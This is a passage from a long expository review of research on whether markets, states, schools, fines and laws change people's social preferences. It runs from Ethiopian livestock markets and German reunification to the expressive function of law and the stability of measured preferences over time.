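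The large increase may reflect measurement error, since stories are only a rough guide to how much people traded, and such errors make the simple comparison understate the link. However, traders also carried religions and ideas along their routes, and these could have changed people's values without markets. For trust, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero when Enke compared only societies within the same modern country. His method also counts words without their context, so a tale about a dishonest merchant could make a society seem both more commercial and more concerned with guilt. Enke calls his evidence of a causal effect tentative. In an article for the IMF (2025), he names family structure as another influence, since societies with looser family ties also tend to have more universalist values.

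Rustagi (2024), *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, a working paper revised in 2025, offers stronger causal evidence. It studies the Arsi Oromo of Ethiopia, whose homeland had no trading centres until Emperor Menelik conquered it in the late nineteenth century. Menelik built military camps on easily defended sites. Soldiers and their families began trading there, and the camps became markets after his death in 1913. The Arsi had settled the area before the camps were built and rarely moved, partly because they believed that living on ancestral land gave them spiritual protection. How close they lived to a market therefore had little to do with their values.

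Rustagi compared people from the same clan who used the same market but lived at different distances from it. Participants played a public goods game once with an anonymous partner and, as in Engl, Riedl and Weber's experiment, filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each amount their partner might contribute. Rustagi scored each person by how closely their contributions rose with their partner's, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match in ranking.

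People who lived 1.1 hours' walk farther from the market scored 0.18 lower. They also spent six fewer hours a month guarding the forest their group managed in common, and their groups banned grazing there for less of the year. The forest work matters because it took place outside both the market and the laboratory.

Rustagi's explanation is that the Arsi trade mainly livestock, and a buyer can't easily tell whether a cow is healthy. Far from a market, people buy from neighbours, who would lose their reputation if they cheated. Near a market they deal with people they may not meet again, so they have more need of honesty. To test this, Rustagi looked at other markets, where people mostly sold goods a buyer could inspect. Living near one of these made people more prosperous but no more cooperative. People who visited the livestock markets on the main day for animals were more cooperative, but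 visits on the second day, when traders sold mostly other goods, made no difference. If wealth or contact with outsiders generally made people more cooperative, living near the other markets and visiting on the second day should have done so too.

This result runs against Bowles's conjecture that trade between strangers weakens cooperation. But Arsi traders are not entirely anonymous. They announce their clan when they meet, and others can punish a cheater's clan. Markets without this custom might affect cooperation differently. Effects may also vary with a country's wealth. *Markets and Morality* reports that markets' effects on donations and on attitudes to outsiders became insignificant in higher-income nations.

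Rustagi's evidence that markets affect values is better than that from the mouse experiment or its successors, and it suggests that markets increase cooperation. But it does not show that trading itself taught people to cooperate. Groups near markets also had stricter written grazing rules, which may have sustained cooperation, as the rules did in Engl, Riedl and Weber's main experiment. The Arsi still use these markets, so nobody knows whether they would stay willing to cooperate if the markets closed.

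## Do political regimes and schools change social preferences?

A state can control more of people's lives than a market can, because it can run the schools, decide which jobs exist and punish those who break its rules. To find out whether this control changes people's values, researchers often compare people on either side of a border between two states, sometimes long after the border has disappeared.

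Such a comparison isolates the effect of the states only if the two populations were alike before the border existed and the border was not drawn to separate people with different values. It also requires that people did not move to the side that suited them, and that no other influence on values, such as a war or a change of religion, affected one side more than the other.

### East and West Germans on the role of the state

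Germany seemed to meet these conditions. The East lived under communism until 1990, and since then both halves have had the same political and economic system. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006, published 2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a survey that asked Germans who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say it should be mostly or only the state.

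Some of this gap reflected self-interest, because the East was poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country. Adjusting for these transfers removed about a quarter of the gap.

The gap was much larger among older people. Depending on the question, it was 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier and 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975. Older East Germans had lived under communism for longer, so this pattern suggests the regime changed their views. It fits Bowles's comparison with accents less well, because the oldest group had grown up before communism and, by that comparison, should have been less affected than people who went to school under it.

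Between 1997 and 2002, the gap between East and West Germans' views shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two-thirds of the change came from individuals changing their views and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at this pace the two groups would agree within 20 to 40 years of reunification.

Convergence was slower than forecast on most of the questions. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added answers from 2017 and found that it had slowed sharply. East Germans were still 9.8 points more likely than West Germans to favour state support for the sick, and this gap had shrunk by only 1.5 points in 15 years. At that rate, it would take another 98 years to close. The gap would take 144 years to close for support in old age and 208 for support for people needing care. Views on unemployment, however, were on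 course to converge by about 2025. Among the 2,327 people who answered all three surveys, there was no significant convergence after 2002.

Parents may be passing these views on. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one parent from the East were significantly more in favour of the state on two of the five questions. Being born in the East made no detectable difference once the researchers took parents' origins into account. But the researchers did not adjust for parents' income, which might explain some of the difference between people with and without a parent from the East.

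According to *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?*, Turkish migrants in West Germany also favoured state support more than West Germans did on most of the five questions in 1997, though the gap was smaller than the one between East and West Germans. A preference for a strong state can therefore have sources other than communism.

### What Germany was like before 1945

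Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, showed that the areas that became East and West Germany already differed before the war. In 1925, blue-collar workers made up about 47 per cent of the labour force in the future East and 36 per cent in the future West. In the December 1924 election, left-wing parties won 41 per cent of the vote in the future East and 25 per cent in the future West. The communists' share was about twice as high in the future East.

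Looking only at places near the border does not solve the problem. The line the Allies agreed on in 1944 followed the boundaries of existing states and provinces, which had their own histories. Even among the 59 counties that touched the line, the share of blue-collar workers was 7.3 percentage points higher on the eastern side.

The war and its aftermath added further differences. East Germans paid 1,065 Reichsmarks a head in reparations, compared with 23 in the West. About a fifth of the East's population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who left were better educated and more often self-employed than people who had always lived in the West, and later surveys found that they wanted a smaller role for the state. Their departure would have widened the gap in attitudes, because it left fewer people with these views in the East and more in the West.

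Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln believe that their method escapes this criticism, because the gap grows with the time people spent under communism and because individuals changed their views after 1990. But selective migration could also have produced the first pattern, a larger gap among older people, because those who were adults before 1961 had a chance to leave, while those born later did not.

The changes after 1990 are better evidence, because individuals' views should not have moved closer together under the same system if the gap had come only from who left and who stayed. Becker and colleagues accept that communism had some lasting effect on political preferences, but think earlier studies may have exaggerated it. They also cite evidence that, within the East, the successor to the ruling communist party did worse near the western border, where the regime had been harsher, although the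 communists had if anything been stronger there before the war.

### Wanting the state to help and helping others

People give up nothing when they say in a survey that the state should support the sick, and their answers may reflect beliefs as well as preferences. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions determine people's lives. Someone who thinks this will want more public support for the poor than someone who blames the poor for their poverty, even if both care about the poor equally.

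Becker and colleagues describe solidarity games in which students in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, and Essen, in the west, could share money they won with players who won nothing. East Germans showed less solidarity than West Germans in both 1995 and 2009, and the difference did not shrink. West Germans studying in Magdeburg behaved somewhat like their eastern classmates, either because they had adapted or because people who already behaved that way were more willing to move there.

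East Germans also trust other people less, and that gap has not closed either. Communism may have caused both differences, but because neither has shrunk since reunification, that conclusion requires assuming that East and West were alike before communism. They probably weren't, since Protestants in the future East were already taking communion much less often in the 1900s, which may mean that community life was weaker there. Trust in institutions, by contrast, has converged since reunification. The German evidence that communism changed people's views of the state is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed how they treat each other.

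### Rule-breaking in the Kuba Kingdom

Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, measured behaviour directly and studied much older institutions. The Kuba Kingdom, founded in the early seventeenth century in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had taxes, a police force, juries and courts of appeal. The Lele, across the Kasai river, had no central state, and an anthropologist who lived among them wrote that nobody in a village could give orders and expect others to obey. Yet the Lele and the central Kuba groups trace their descent to the same migration and speak related languages.

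The researchers studied 499 people in the city of Kananga, 80 of them Kuba. All now lived under the same authorities, so present-day policing could not explain differences between the Kuba and the others. Each participant sat alone in a tent with thirty 100-franc notes, together worth two or three days' wages, and a die with three black and three white sides. Before each roll, she privately decided which colour stood for her and which for another party, such as a fellow citizen or the provincial government. She was then supposed to put one note in the envelope of the party whose colour came up. Nobody could tell whether she had changed her mind after seeing the result, but honest players would give away about 15 of the 30 notes on average.

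On average, participants gave away only 10 notes. Kuba participants gave about one note fewer than everyone else, and the central Kuba gave about 1.4 fewer than the Lele. In a separate ultimatum game, participants divided banknotes in private and could pocket some of them. Ten per cent of the Kuba, only eight people, pocketed some, compared with 3.8 per cent of the others.

The same participants also played dictator games, in which they could keep as much as they liked without breaking any rule. The Kuba gave almost the same amount as the others, and the difference between the central Kuba and the Lele was less than 1 franc out of 1,000. The Kuba seem to differ in how willing they are to break a rule for gain, not in how much they care about the other person.

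Lowes and colleagues explain this with a model by Guido Tabellini, in which parents care how their children behave but not why. If courts and police will keep a child honest anyway, parents have less reason to teach her to dislike cheating. Similarly, in Bisin and Verdier's model, neighbours who share a parent's values do some of the teaching for her. When the researchers asked which qualities children should learn at home, Kuba parents were an average of 16 percentage points less likely than Lele parents to choose obedience, responsibility, tolerance and unselfishness. The two groups did not differ significantly on qualities such as imagination and independence.

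This is crowding-out over centuries, and it runs against the idea that living under good laws teaches people to follow rules for their own sake. But the evidence comes from only one kingdom, and the comparison with the Lele involves 105 people from two populations that have had four hundred years to grow apart for other reasons. Lowes and colleagues found no sign that income, farmland or treatment by colonial and later governments explained the result, but they could not check everything. Studying more kingdoms would help with this, whereas recruiting more participants would not.

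Their sample also consists of people whose families left home. In *Culture in Historical Political Economy*, Lowes (2022) notes that migrants may not be typical of the places they came from, and that their inherited values may fade in a new setting. But she also describes a study of Congolese city-dwellers, some of whose ancestors came from areas where the colonial regime had let companies exploit villagers for rubber. Among second-generation migrants, the gaps in wealth and education between the two groups had closed, but the gaps in trust and sharing had mostly persisted.

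### Trust across a vanished border

From 1775 to 1919, villages only seven kilometres apart in north-eastern Romania lay on opposite sides of the border between Austria and the Ottoman, later Russian, lands. Karaja and Rubin (2022), in *The cultural transmission of trust norms*, had villagers play trust games about a century after the border disappeared. People on the formerly Austrian side trusted outsiders more if their families had roots in the village.

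Newcomers live under the same local conditions as families with roots in the village, so the importance of family roots suggests that parents passed the habit on. In a 2017 working paper version of the study, Rubin and Karaja reported that people on the Ottoman and Russian side trusted outsiders less but their fellow villagers more. They suggested that harsher taxation had made people there wary of strangers. If so, families may have handed down a belief about strangers rather than a lower concern for them. The amount people send in a trust game can reflect either. The study covered only three villages, so a local difference could also have produced the result.

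### Mentors, preschools and classmates

Researchers can run stronger tests with children, because they can randomly assign hundreds of them to different programmes. In a study published in 2020, Fabian Kosse and colleagues offered mentors to a random selection of primary school children from disadvantaged families in Germany. The mentors, mostly university students, spent time with the children regularly for about a year.

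The researchers combined three measures into one score: how much children gave up to benefit others, how much they trusted others, and how considerate their mothers said they were. Mentored children scored higher, and still did in a follow-up two years later. The effect was large enough that mentoring might close the gap between poorer and better-off children. The giving measure is the best evidence that values changed, because trust partly reflects beliefs and the mothers knew whether their child had a mentor.

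Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2020) measured preferences after an even longer interval. In Chicago Heights, near Chicago, researchers had randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-time preschool, a programme that taught and paid their parents to help them learn, or neither. At seven or eight, the children made decisions about dividing real rewards. Preschool had made children more inclined to divide things equally, while the parent programme had led them to put more weight on making the total as large as possible. A measure of generosity alone could have missed this difference.

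Gautam Rao (2019) studied how having poor classmates affected wealthy pupils in Delhi, where many elite private schools had to reserve places for poor children from 2007. The rule applied to new intakes, so Rao could compare wealthy pupils in these year groups with older pupils at the same schools and with pupils at schools the policy did not affect. Wealthy pupils with poor classmates volunteered more for charity and shared more in dictator games. They were also less likely to discriminate when choosing teammates for a relay race, in which picking a slower rich child over a faster poor one could lose them a prize. Rao tested them while they still shared classrooms with poor children, so his results do not show whether the change would last after they left school.

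In Turkey, Sule Alan and colleagues (2021) tested a programme that taught children to see situations from other people's point of view. They introduced it in randomly chosen primary schools that had taken in many Syrian refugees. It reduced violence between pupils and increased friendships between Turkish and Syrian children. In games with real rewards, pupils also became more trusting and more generous, both to classmates and to anonymous children at other schools. The results with anonymous children matter because pupils might be kinder to classmates simply because they expect kindness in return.

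These programmes changed how children spent their time and with whom, whereas a new textbook may have a narrower effect. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced a new school curriculum at different times, and Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) compared students at Peking University who had studied under the old and new versions. The government had stated its aims for the curriculum, so the researchers could check whether it had achieved them. Students taught under the new version thought better of China's political system and were more sceptical of free markets, even after they had left school. As in Germany, the state's effect on people's opinions about how to run a country was clearer than its effect on their behaviour, for which the evidence was mixed.

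### Does studying economics make people selfish?

Economics courses often assume that people are self-interested, and students might come to see self-interest as normal or sensible. In 1981, Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported that graduate students in economics put 20 per cent of their money into the common pot in a public goods game, compared with 49 per cent for other participants. Later experiments also found economics students less cooperative. But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, and students who have learned to analyse such games may treat them as puzzles.

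Daniele Girardi, Bowles and two co-authors measured the same students' generosity and other social preferences before and after four intermediate microeconomics courses, and compared the changes with those among students not taking the courses. They found no discernible effect on how self-interested the students were or how self-interested they thought others were, whatever the course taught. The students' political opinions barely changed either.

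This suggests that selection explains much of the difference between economists and others. But the study covered a single term, and students in an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one. If economics changes people in their first few weeks of study, or only after years in the profession, Girardi and his colleagues would have missed the change.

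## When incentives and laws strengthen social preferences

Most of the incentives described so far either weakened people's social motives or left them unchanged. But in some experiments, a small fine or a law with almost no penalty has increased cooperation by more than the penalty alone can explain.

### A small fine in the Colombian commons

In the experiments for *Norms from outside and from inside* (2004), the economist Juan Camilo Cárdenas had rural Colombians who depended on local natural resources play a game about sharing such a resource. In a version with the same dilemma, described in his *Social Norms and Behavior in the Local Commons* (2009), five players each take between 1 and 8 units, and every unit taken lowers the group's total earnings. If everyone takes 1, each player earns 758 pesos. A player who takes 8 while the others take 1 earns 880, but if everyone takes 8, each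 earns only 320.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that in the 2004 study, villagers who faced no fine took 44 per cent less than self-interest predicts. The experimenter then announced how much each villager should take for the good of the group, and introduced a small fine for taking more. Villagers now took 55 per cent less than self-interest predicts, even after allowing for the fine. A larger fine had almost no further effect, which suggests that villagers were not responding to its cost. Cárdenas thought the fine served as a reminder that their choices affected everyone.

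The fine came with an announcement, so this experiment cannot show that the fine was necessary. It may not have been, since in the larger set of experiments that Cárdenas reported in 2009, people also responded to a rule that carried no penalty.

In an earlier experiment, by contrast, a limit backed by fines reduced firewood collection only briefly. Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, asked 112 Colombian villagers how many months they would spend collecting firewood, which damaged the group's water supply. After several rounds, five groups of eight faced a limit of one month. Each player had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round, and inspected players paid a fine for every month above the limit. The average fell from 4.3 months to less than 2 in the first round under the limit, but rose back to 4.1 in the last three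 rounds.

The fine gave even a selfish player a reason to collect less, so villagers who collected as much as before were showing less restraint. Before the limit, they collected about 3.5 months less than would have earned them the most. This gap grew to 5 months when the limit was new and then shrank to 1.7, and in four of the five groups it almost disappeared. Nine other groups had no limit but could talk for three minutes between rounds, and their restraint grew and lasted. According to Boston Review, Bowles's book *The Moral Economy* uses a Colombian fine with this outcome as an example of crowding-out.

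A weak penalty may work only while people believe that others are complying. The villagers heard their group's total after every round, so they could tell when others were ignoring the limit. In a third Colombian experiment, with 128 villagers, even a low fine kept cooperation from breaking down. Some groups voted on whether to have a fine, and those that rejected it cooperated well at first but less as the game went on. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that a fine spares cooperative players from punishing cheats by taking more themselves.

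### Punishment by other players

People may resent an outsider's fine as an attempt to control or exploit them. They have less reason to resent a fine from another player who pays to impose it and gets nothing in return. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied such fines in a 2002 public goods experiment with 240 students. Players saw what the others in their group had contributed and could spend money to reduce someone's earnings by three times as much. Nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not benefit if the target contributed more later. Even so, 84 per cent of players punished someone at least once. Contributions rose over time when players could punish each other and fell when they could not.

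Some of this was ordinary deterrence, since a selfish player will also contribute to avoid a large fine. Better evidence of crowding-in comes from games in which disapproval does not reduce its target's earnings. David Masclet and colleagues let 140 American and French students express disapproval of each other's contributions, which raised contributions about as much as letting them impose fines. In Zimbabwe, Abigail Barr found that villagers contributed more once they had to announce their contributions and others could criticise them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think people in such experiments feel ashamed. The Zimbabwean villagers may also have worried about how their neighbours would treat them after the game.

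Punishment can also reassure people that others will not take advantage of them. At Hokkaido University in Japan, students who faced no fine themselves contributed more when experimenters told them that other players would pay a fine for not cooperating. They may have wanted to cooperate all along and contributed more only because they now expected others to cooperate too. If so, the fine changed their beliefs about others, not their values.

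Peer punishment works badly where people disagree about who deserves it. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 places around the world. In some places, players often punished people who had contributed more than others. This was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak. In many places, the cost of punishing and being punished left players poorer on average than they would have been without punishment. Generous players who are punished this way tend to give less afterwards, apparently because they feel hostile rather than ashamed.

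### How a law can work without a penalty

Legal scholars use the term "expressive function of law" for the effect a law has by stating what is right or normal, apart from its penalties. Cass Sunstein (1996) argued in *On the Expressive Function of Law* that governments can use such statements to change social norms, which can change behaviour even where the police rarely enforce the law.

Robert Cooter (1998), in *Expressive Law and Economics*, explained how a law might do this when more than one pattern of behaviour can sustain itself. If few people clean up after their dogs, an owner who doesn't will hear no complaints, but she can expect her neighbours to object if nearly everyone else does. A new law can move a town from the first pattern to the second because it makes neighbours feel entitled to complain and leads owners to expect complaints. Cooter thought that some people would also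 come to value obeying the law for its own sake.

Richard McAdams developed an explanation that does not require anyone's values to change. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time. Each would like to go first, but would rather give way than crash. If a sign gives one road priority, each driver can predict what the other will probably do, so both have a reason to follow the sign even if no police officer is watching. The sign creates a focal point, an outcome that people expect each other to choose. A focal point can help people who want to match what others do, including conditional cooperators. It won't lead a selfish player to contribute to a public good, because he earns more by giving nothing, no matter what he expects the others to do.

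### When should penalties be milder or stricter?

Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, combined penalties, reputation and the information in a law in one model. In a simplified version, a person obeys if

v + y + Δ ≥ c,

where v is how much she cares about doing the right thing, y is the penalty for disobeying and c is what obeying costs her. Δ is the effect on her reputation. It equals the difference between the average v of people who obey and the average v of people who don't, multiplied by μ, the importance she attaches to her reputation.

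Suppose that v ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values proportionately more common, and that c is 1 and μ is 0.9. Without a penalty, the 60 per cent of people with v above 0.63 obey. A penalty of 0.1 lowers this cut-off to 0.5, and 75 per cent obey. If reputation had mattered no more than before, only 72 per cent would have obeyed. The extra 3 points come from stigma. As more people obey, those who still refuse are more selfish on average, and their average v falls from 0.42 to 0.33. The average among people who obey falls by less, from 0.83 to 0.78. The gap therefore widens, so the penalty has strengthened a social motive without changing anyone's v.

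The opposite happens with rare acts such as giving a kidney to a stranger. People who do this earn great honour, and a reward that made such donations more common would reduce that honour.

Economists usually recommend a penalty equal to the harm an offence does to others. Bénabou and Tirole subtract from this the reputation an offender already loses. In the example, if disobeying does harm of 0.5, the best penalty is 0.1, because a person at the cut-off of 0.5 also loses 0.4 in reputation. For most distributions of v, penalties should therefore be highest when obeying and disobeying are both common, and lower when nearly everyone does the same thing.

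This calculation assumes that people know as much as the government does. Bénabou and Tirole also consider a government that knows more, perhaps because it has tax records that show how many people pay. Citizens then treat the penalty as a clue to what the government knows. The government has a reason to take this into account only if penalties are costly to use, in which case it would rather get people to obey for other reasons. Otherwise it can set penalties at whatever level produces the right behaviour.

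Whether the government should then choose a milder or a stricter penalty depends on what citizens would learn from it. If the government knows that most people willingly pay their taxes, it needs only a mild penalty, and a harsh one would suggest that evasion is common. It should therefore set the penalty lower than it would if everyone already knew that most people pay. If it knows instead that a pollutant is more harmful than people realise, it has good reason to set a high penalty, and people who care about the harm they do will pollute less when they infer the danger from it. It should therefore set the penalty higher than it would if everyone already knew the danger. In both cases, citizens understand how the government chooses penalties and work out the truth from the one it picks.

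Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment that fits the first case. Pairs of players did a task whose result depended on whichever player made less effort. When the experimenters imposed a penalty for slacking, effort rose. When a third person who had watched an earlier round chose the penalty, players who had worked hard concluded that their partners had not and reduced their own effort.

### Obligations, votes and symbolic fines

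Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova studied the effect of a rule's stated obligation separately from that of the penalty for breaking it. In a public goods game with 210 Italian students, they told some that they were obliged to contribute a certain amount. This raised contributions, and raised them more when the students also faced a small chance of a penalty or reward. A larger incentive did not raise contributions further, and it had no effect without the stated obligation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that the incentive drew attention to the obligation, much as the fine in Colombia seems to have done.

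Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) tested whether it matters who adopts a mild law. Their 102 Swiss students played a public goods game with a fine too small to make contributing worthwhile for a selfish player. Contributions hardly changed when the experimenters imposed the fine but rose substantially when players approved it in a vote, largely because each vote in favour led players to expect higher contributions from the others. But groups that vote for a fine may be more cooperative to begin with. Pedro Dal Bó and colleagues (2010) addressed this by having a computer sometimes ignore the votes and decide at random. Among players who had voted the same way, those whose group had chosen the rule still cooperated more than those who got the same rule from the computer. Voting does not always have a large effect. The majority vote studied by Engl and colleagues produced only a modest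 spillover to the unregulated game.

Patricia Funk (2007) looked for a similar effect in Swiss elections. Several cantons had fined people a negligible amount for not voting, and turnout fell significantly when they abolished the fine. Postal voting spared people trouble worth much more to them than the fine, but did not raise turnout. This suggests that people had voted because they took the fine as a sign that voting was a duty.

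A fine can raise turnout without teaching people to value voting. Michael Bechtel and colleagues studied the Swiss canton of Vaud, which enforced compulsory voting for part of the twentieth century. Compulsion raised turnout in federal referendums by 30 percentage points, but the effect disappeared soon after the canton ended the policy. If people had come to value voting for its own sake, some of them should have kept voting.

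Laws can also affect what people think others approve of. In *Law and Norms*, Tom Lane, Daniele Nosenzo and Silvia Sonderegger (2023) asked about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China to rate how acceptable behaviour was on either side of a legal limit, such as driving slightly below or above the speed limit. Participants earned money if their rating matched the one others gave. For several kinds of behaviour, ratings dropped sharply at the legal limit. Driving a little faster does only a little more harm, so without a law the ratings should have changed gradually. This is strong evidence that laws affect perceived norms, but participants were judging other people's opinions, which may differ from their own.

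### Ireland's levy on plastic bags

In March 2002, Ireland introduced a levy of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and within two weeks their use had fallen by 94 per cent. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes contrast this with the day-care fine in Haifa. The Irish government ran a large publicity campaign before the levy began, while the Haifa parents got no explanation. Shoppers also choose a bag deliberately and in front of others, whereas a parent may be late because of traffic, and few other parents will notice.

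They think that the levy strengthened shoppers' social preferences, but its price may explain much of the fall in bag use. In a survey before the levy, shoppers were willing to pay only about 2 cents a bag on average, so a 15-cent charge could have put most of them off even if they felt no shame or duty. The Haifa fine, by contrast, was less than the cost of a babysitter.

Tatiana Homonoff (2018) found that a much smaller charge near Washington, DC, a 5-cent tax on disposable bags, reduced the share of shoppers using them by more than 40 percentage points. A 5-cent bonus for bringing a reusable bag had almost no effect. Shoppers may have seen the tax as a sign of disapproval, but Homonoff argues that people dislike losing 5 cents more than they like gaining it, which would not require any change in how much they care about the environment.

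### Marriage rulings and backlash

In June 2015, the US Supreme Court gave same-sex couples the right to marry nationwide. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people several times before and after the ruling. Afterwards, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed. In a separate experiment before the ruling, people who read that the court would probably decide in favour of same-sex marriage became more supportive themselves and also perceived more support among others. The survey is better evidence of the ruling's effect, but it covered only a few months, and personal attitudes may change more slowly.

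Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) studied a longer period, using about a million responses to an online test of bias between 2005 and 2016. Anti-gay bias was already falling, and it fell faster in states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves. In states where same-sex marriage became legal only through the Supreme Court's ruling, bias increased afterwards. People chose whether to take the test, and these states differed from the others in many ways, so the ruling may not have caused the increase. Benjamin Bishin and colleagues (2016) looked for a backlash against advances in gay rights, in experiments and around earlier Supreme Court decisions, and found none.

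Evidence of backlash is clearer for laws that people saw as an attack on them. After the First World War, Ohio and Indiana banned German from elementary schools. Vasiliki Fouka (2020) found that German Americans who were children under the bans were later more likely to marry within their own group and to give their children German names. They were also less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. These choices came many years after the affected schooling, so they are better evidence of a lasting change in values than a survey taken soon after a ruling.

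An unpopular law can also weaken people's habit of obeying other laws. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study of local taxes in England and Wales, where about 97 per cent of people paid before the government introduced a widely hated poll tax in 1990. Evasion then rose to about 15 per cent. The government replaced the tax after three years, but evasion was still above its original level in 2009 and remained higher where resistance to the poll tax had been strongest.

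### Designing incentives that strengthen motives

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes recommend presenting an incentive so that people can see how changing their behaviour will benefit society. People are then more likely to endorse its purpose and less likely to see it as an insult or an attempt to control them. During a drought in Bogotá, the city government appealed to residents to save water, gave prizes to those who saved most and imposed modest penalties on heavy users. Like the Irish campaign, this one gave people a reason to change their behaviour as well as an incentive.

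Penalties also work better when other people can see them. In an experiment with 72 American students, a weak fine lowered contributions when only the person who paid it knew about it, but raised them when the whole group learned of it, even though no one was named. In a bribery game with 180 British students, inspections by officials alone did not reduce the number of players who demanded a bribe, but fewer players demanded one when citizens could also report them.

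A council that wants the villager to keep repairing the path could therefore explain why the path needs work, let the village vote on any payment or fine, and announce how many people turned up. The announcement will encourage her only if turnout is good. If the council publishes the figure only in good years, then in Bénabou and Tirole's model she learns to treat its silence as bad news.

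## Is there a stable layer beneath changing preferences?

If payments, laws and schools can change how people treat each other, an economist forecasting a policy's effects has to find something that stays the same. It might be a level of patience, risk tolerance or generosity that each person keeps through adult life. Researchers have looked for such traits by asking the same people the same questions twice.

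### Asking twice

Researchers usually report a test-retest correlation. A correlation of 1 means that people's first answers perfectly predict their second answers, and 0 means that they don't help predict them at all. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, collected these correlations from earlier work. In studies of at least 100 people, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk-taking and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. Far fewer researchers had studied the stability of social preferences. In the only such study with at least 100 people, 196 Vietnamese played a public goods game twice, six years apart, and the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.28. The true figures may be lower, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish.

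Chuang and Schechter also followed villagers in Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. The villagers gave quite stable answers to survey questions, such as how many of their neighbours they trusted, but their choices in games were much less stable. They played four versions of the dictator game in 2007 and again in 2009, and a person's first gift did not significantly predict the second in any version. The 2009 round covered only two small villages, so it could have missed a moderate correlation. The estimates for risk-taking were more precise and close to zero.

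Many villagers had probably misunderstood the questions about risk. In 2009, 27 per cent preferred a certain 50,000 guaraníes to a gamble with equal chances of paying 50,000 or 100,000, although the gamble could not leave them worse off. If an equal number guessed and happened to choose the gamble, more than half had not understood the question. Yet excluding those who made this mistake did not raise the correlation. Thefts, illness and changes in income also explained little of the instability.

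### How much of the instability is error?

Random mistakes lower a test-retest correlation even if the preference itself never changes. If a measure is equally reliable both times,

observed correlation = reliability × stability of the underlying preference,

where reliability is the share of the differences between people's answers that does not come from random error. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures of risk-taking, with data from 579,114 people. Reliability averaged 0.61 when people rated their own willingness to take risks, but only 0.25 when they chose between gambles or did similar tasks. With a reliability of 0.25, even a preference that never changed would produce a correlation of 0.25. A correlation of 0.2 would mean that the underlying preference had a stability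 of 0.8. Much of the instability in games is therefore probably error.

Random error can't explain all of the change in people's answers. It lowers the correlation between earlier and later answers by the same amount whether the gap is a month or ten years, but Bagaïni and colleagues found that correlations fell substantially as the gap lengthened, especially for self-ratings. Some people's willingness to take risks therefore seems to change relative to other people's. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) proposed treating a person's risk preference as a range around a fairly stable average, with stress, emotions or an economic crisis causing departures from it. Schildberg-Hörisch concluded that risk preferences are moderately stable, but not stable enough for economists to treat them as constant.

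A Dutch survey may have detected some of these short-term movements. In *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens and Knoef (2025) measured risk aversion and patience daily during March and December 2020. Median risk aversion was 1.69 in both months, but people were more cautious and more patient on days when COVID-19 hospitalisations were rising faster. An increase of 73 percentage points in the daily growth of hospitalisations raised median risk aversion by 0.09 and cut the median rate at which people discounted the future from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent a year. However, only 246 of the 2,020 March respondents took part again in December, so the daily comparisons are mostly between different people. Answers to simpler questions in the same survey showed no daily change.

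Stable averages can also hide changes in individuals. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, found that answers to six survey measures were very stable in aggregate between 2013 and 2015, but this could happen even if many people's answers changed, as long as the changes offset one another. In a study of low-income Americans described in the World Bank's *How stable are time preferences*, average patience barely changed over a year, but the correlation between individuals' patience at the start and end of the year was only 0.4.

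Even a perfect test-retest correlation would not show that policy leaves a taste unchanged. Suppose a subsidy cuts how much each villager cares about the path by three-quarters. A villager at 2 falls to 0.5, and one at 1.2 falls to 0.3. The old and new levels are perfectly correlated, but a forecast based on the old levels would fail. To find out whether a taste survives a policy, researchers have to compare its level with and without the policy.

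### Structural parameters that drift

Macroeconomists have tried to check whether the parameters in their models stay the same when policy changes. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) examined a standard model of the American economy using data from 1955 to 2000. Such models start from the decisions of households and firms so that their forecasts will avoid the Lucas critique. The researchers let selected parameters vary over time, one by one, and estimated how each had changed.

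The central bank's response to inflation became much stronger around 1980, which reflects a change in policy. But the parameters for how often firms and workers reconsider prices and wages also changed, although economists usually treat them as constant. Firms reconsidered their prices more often when inflation was high, so a forecaster who used the frequency from a period of low inflation would underestimate it in a period of high inflation.

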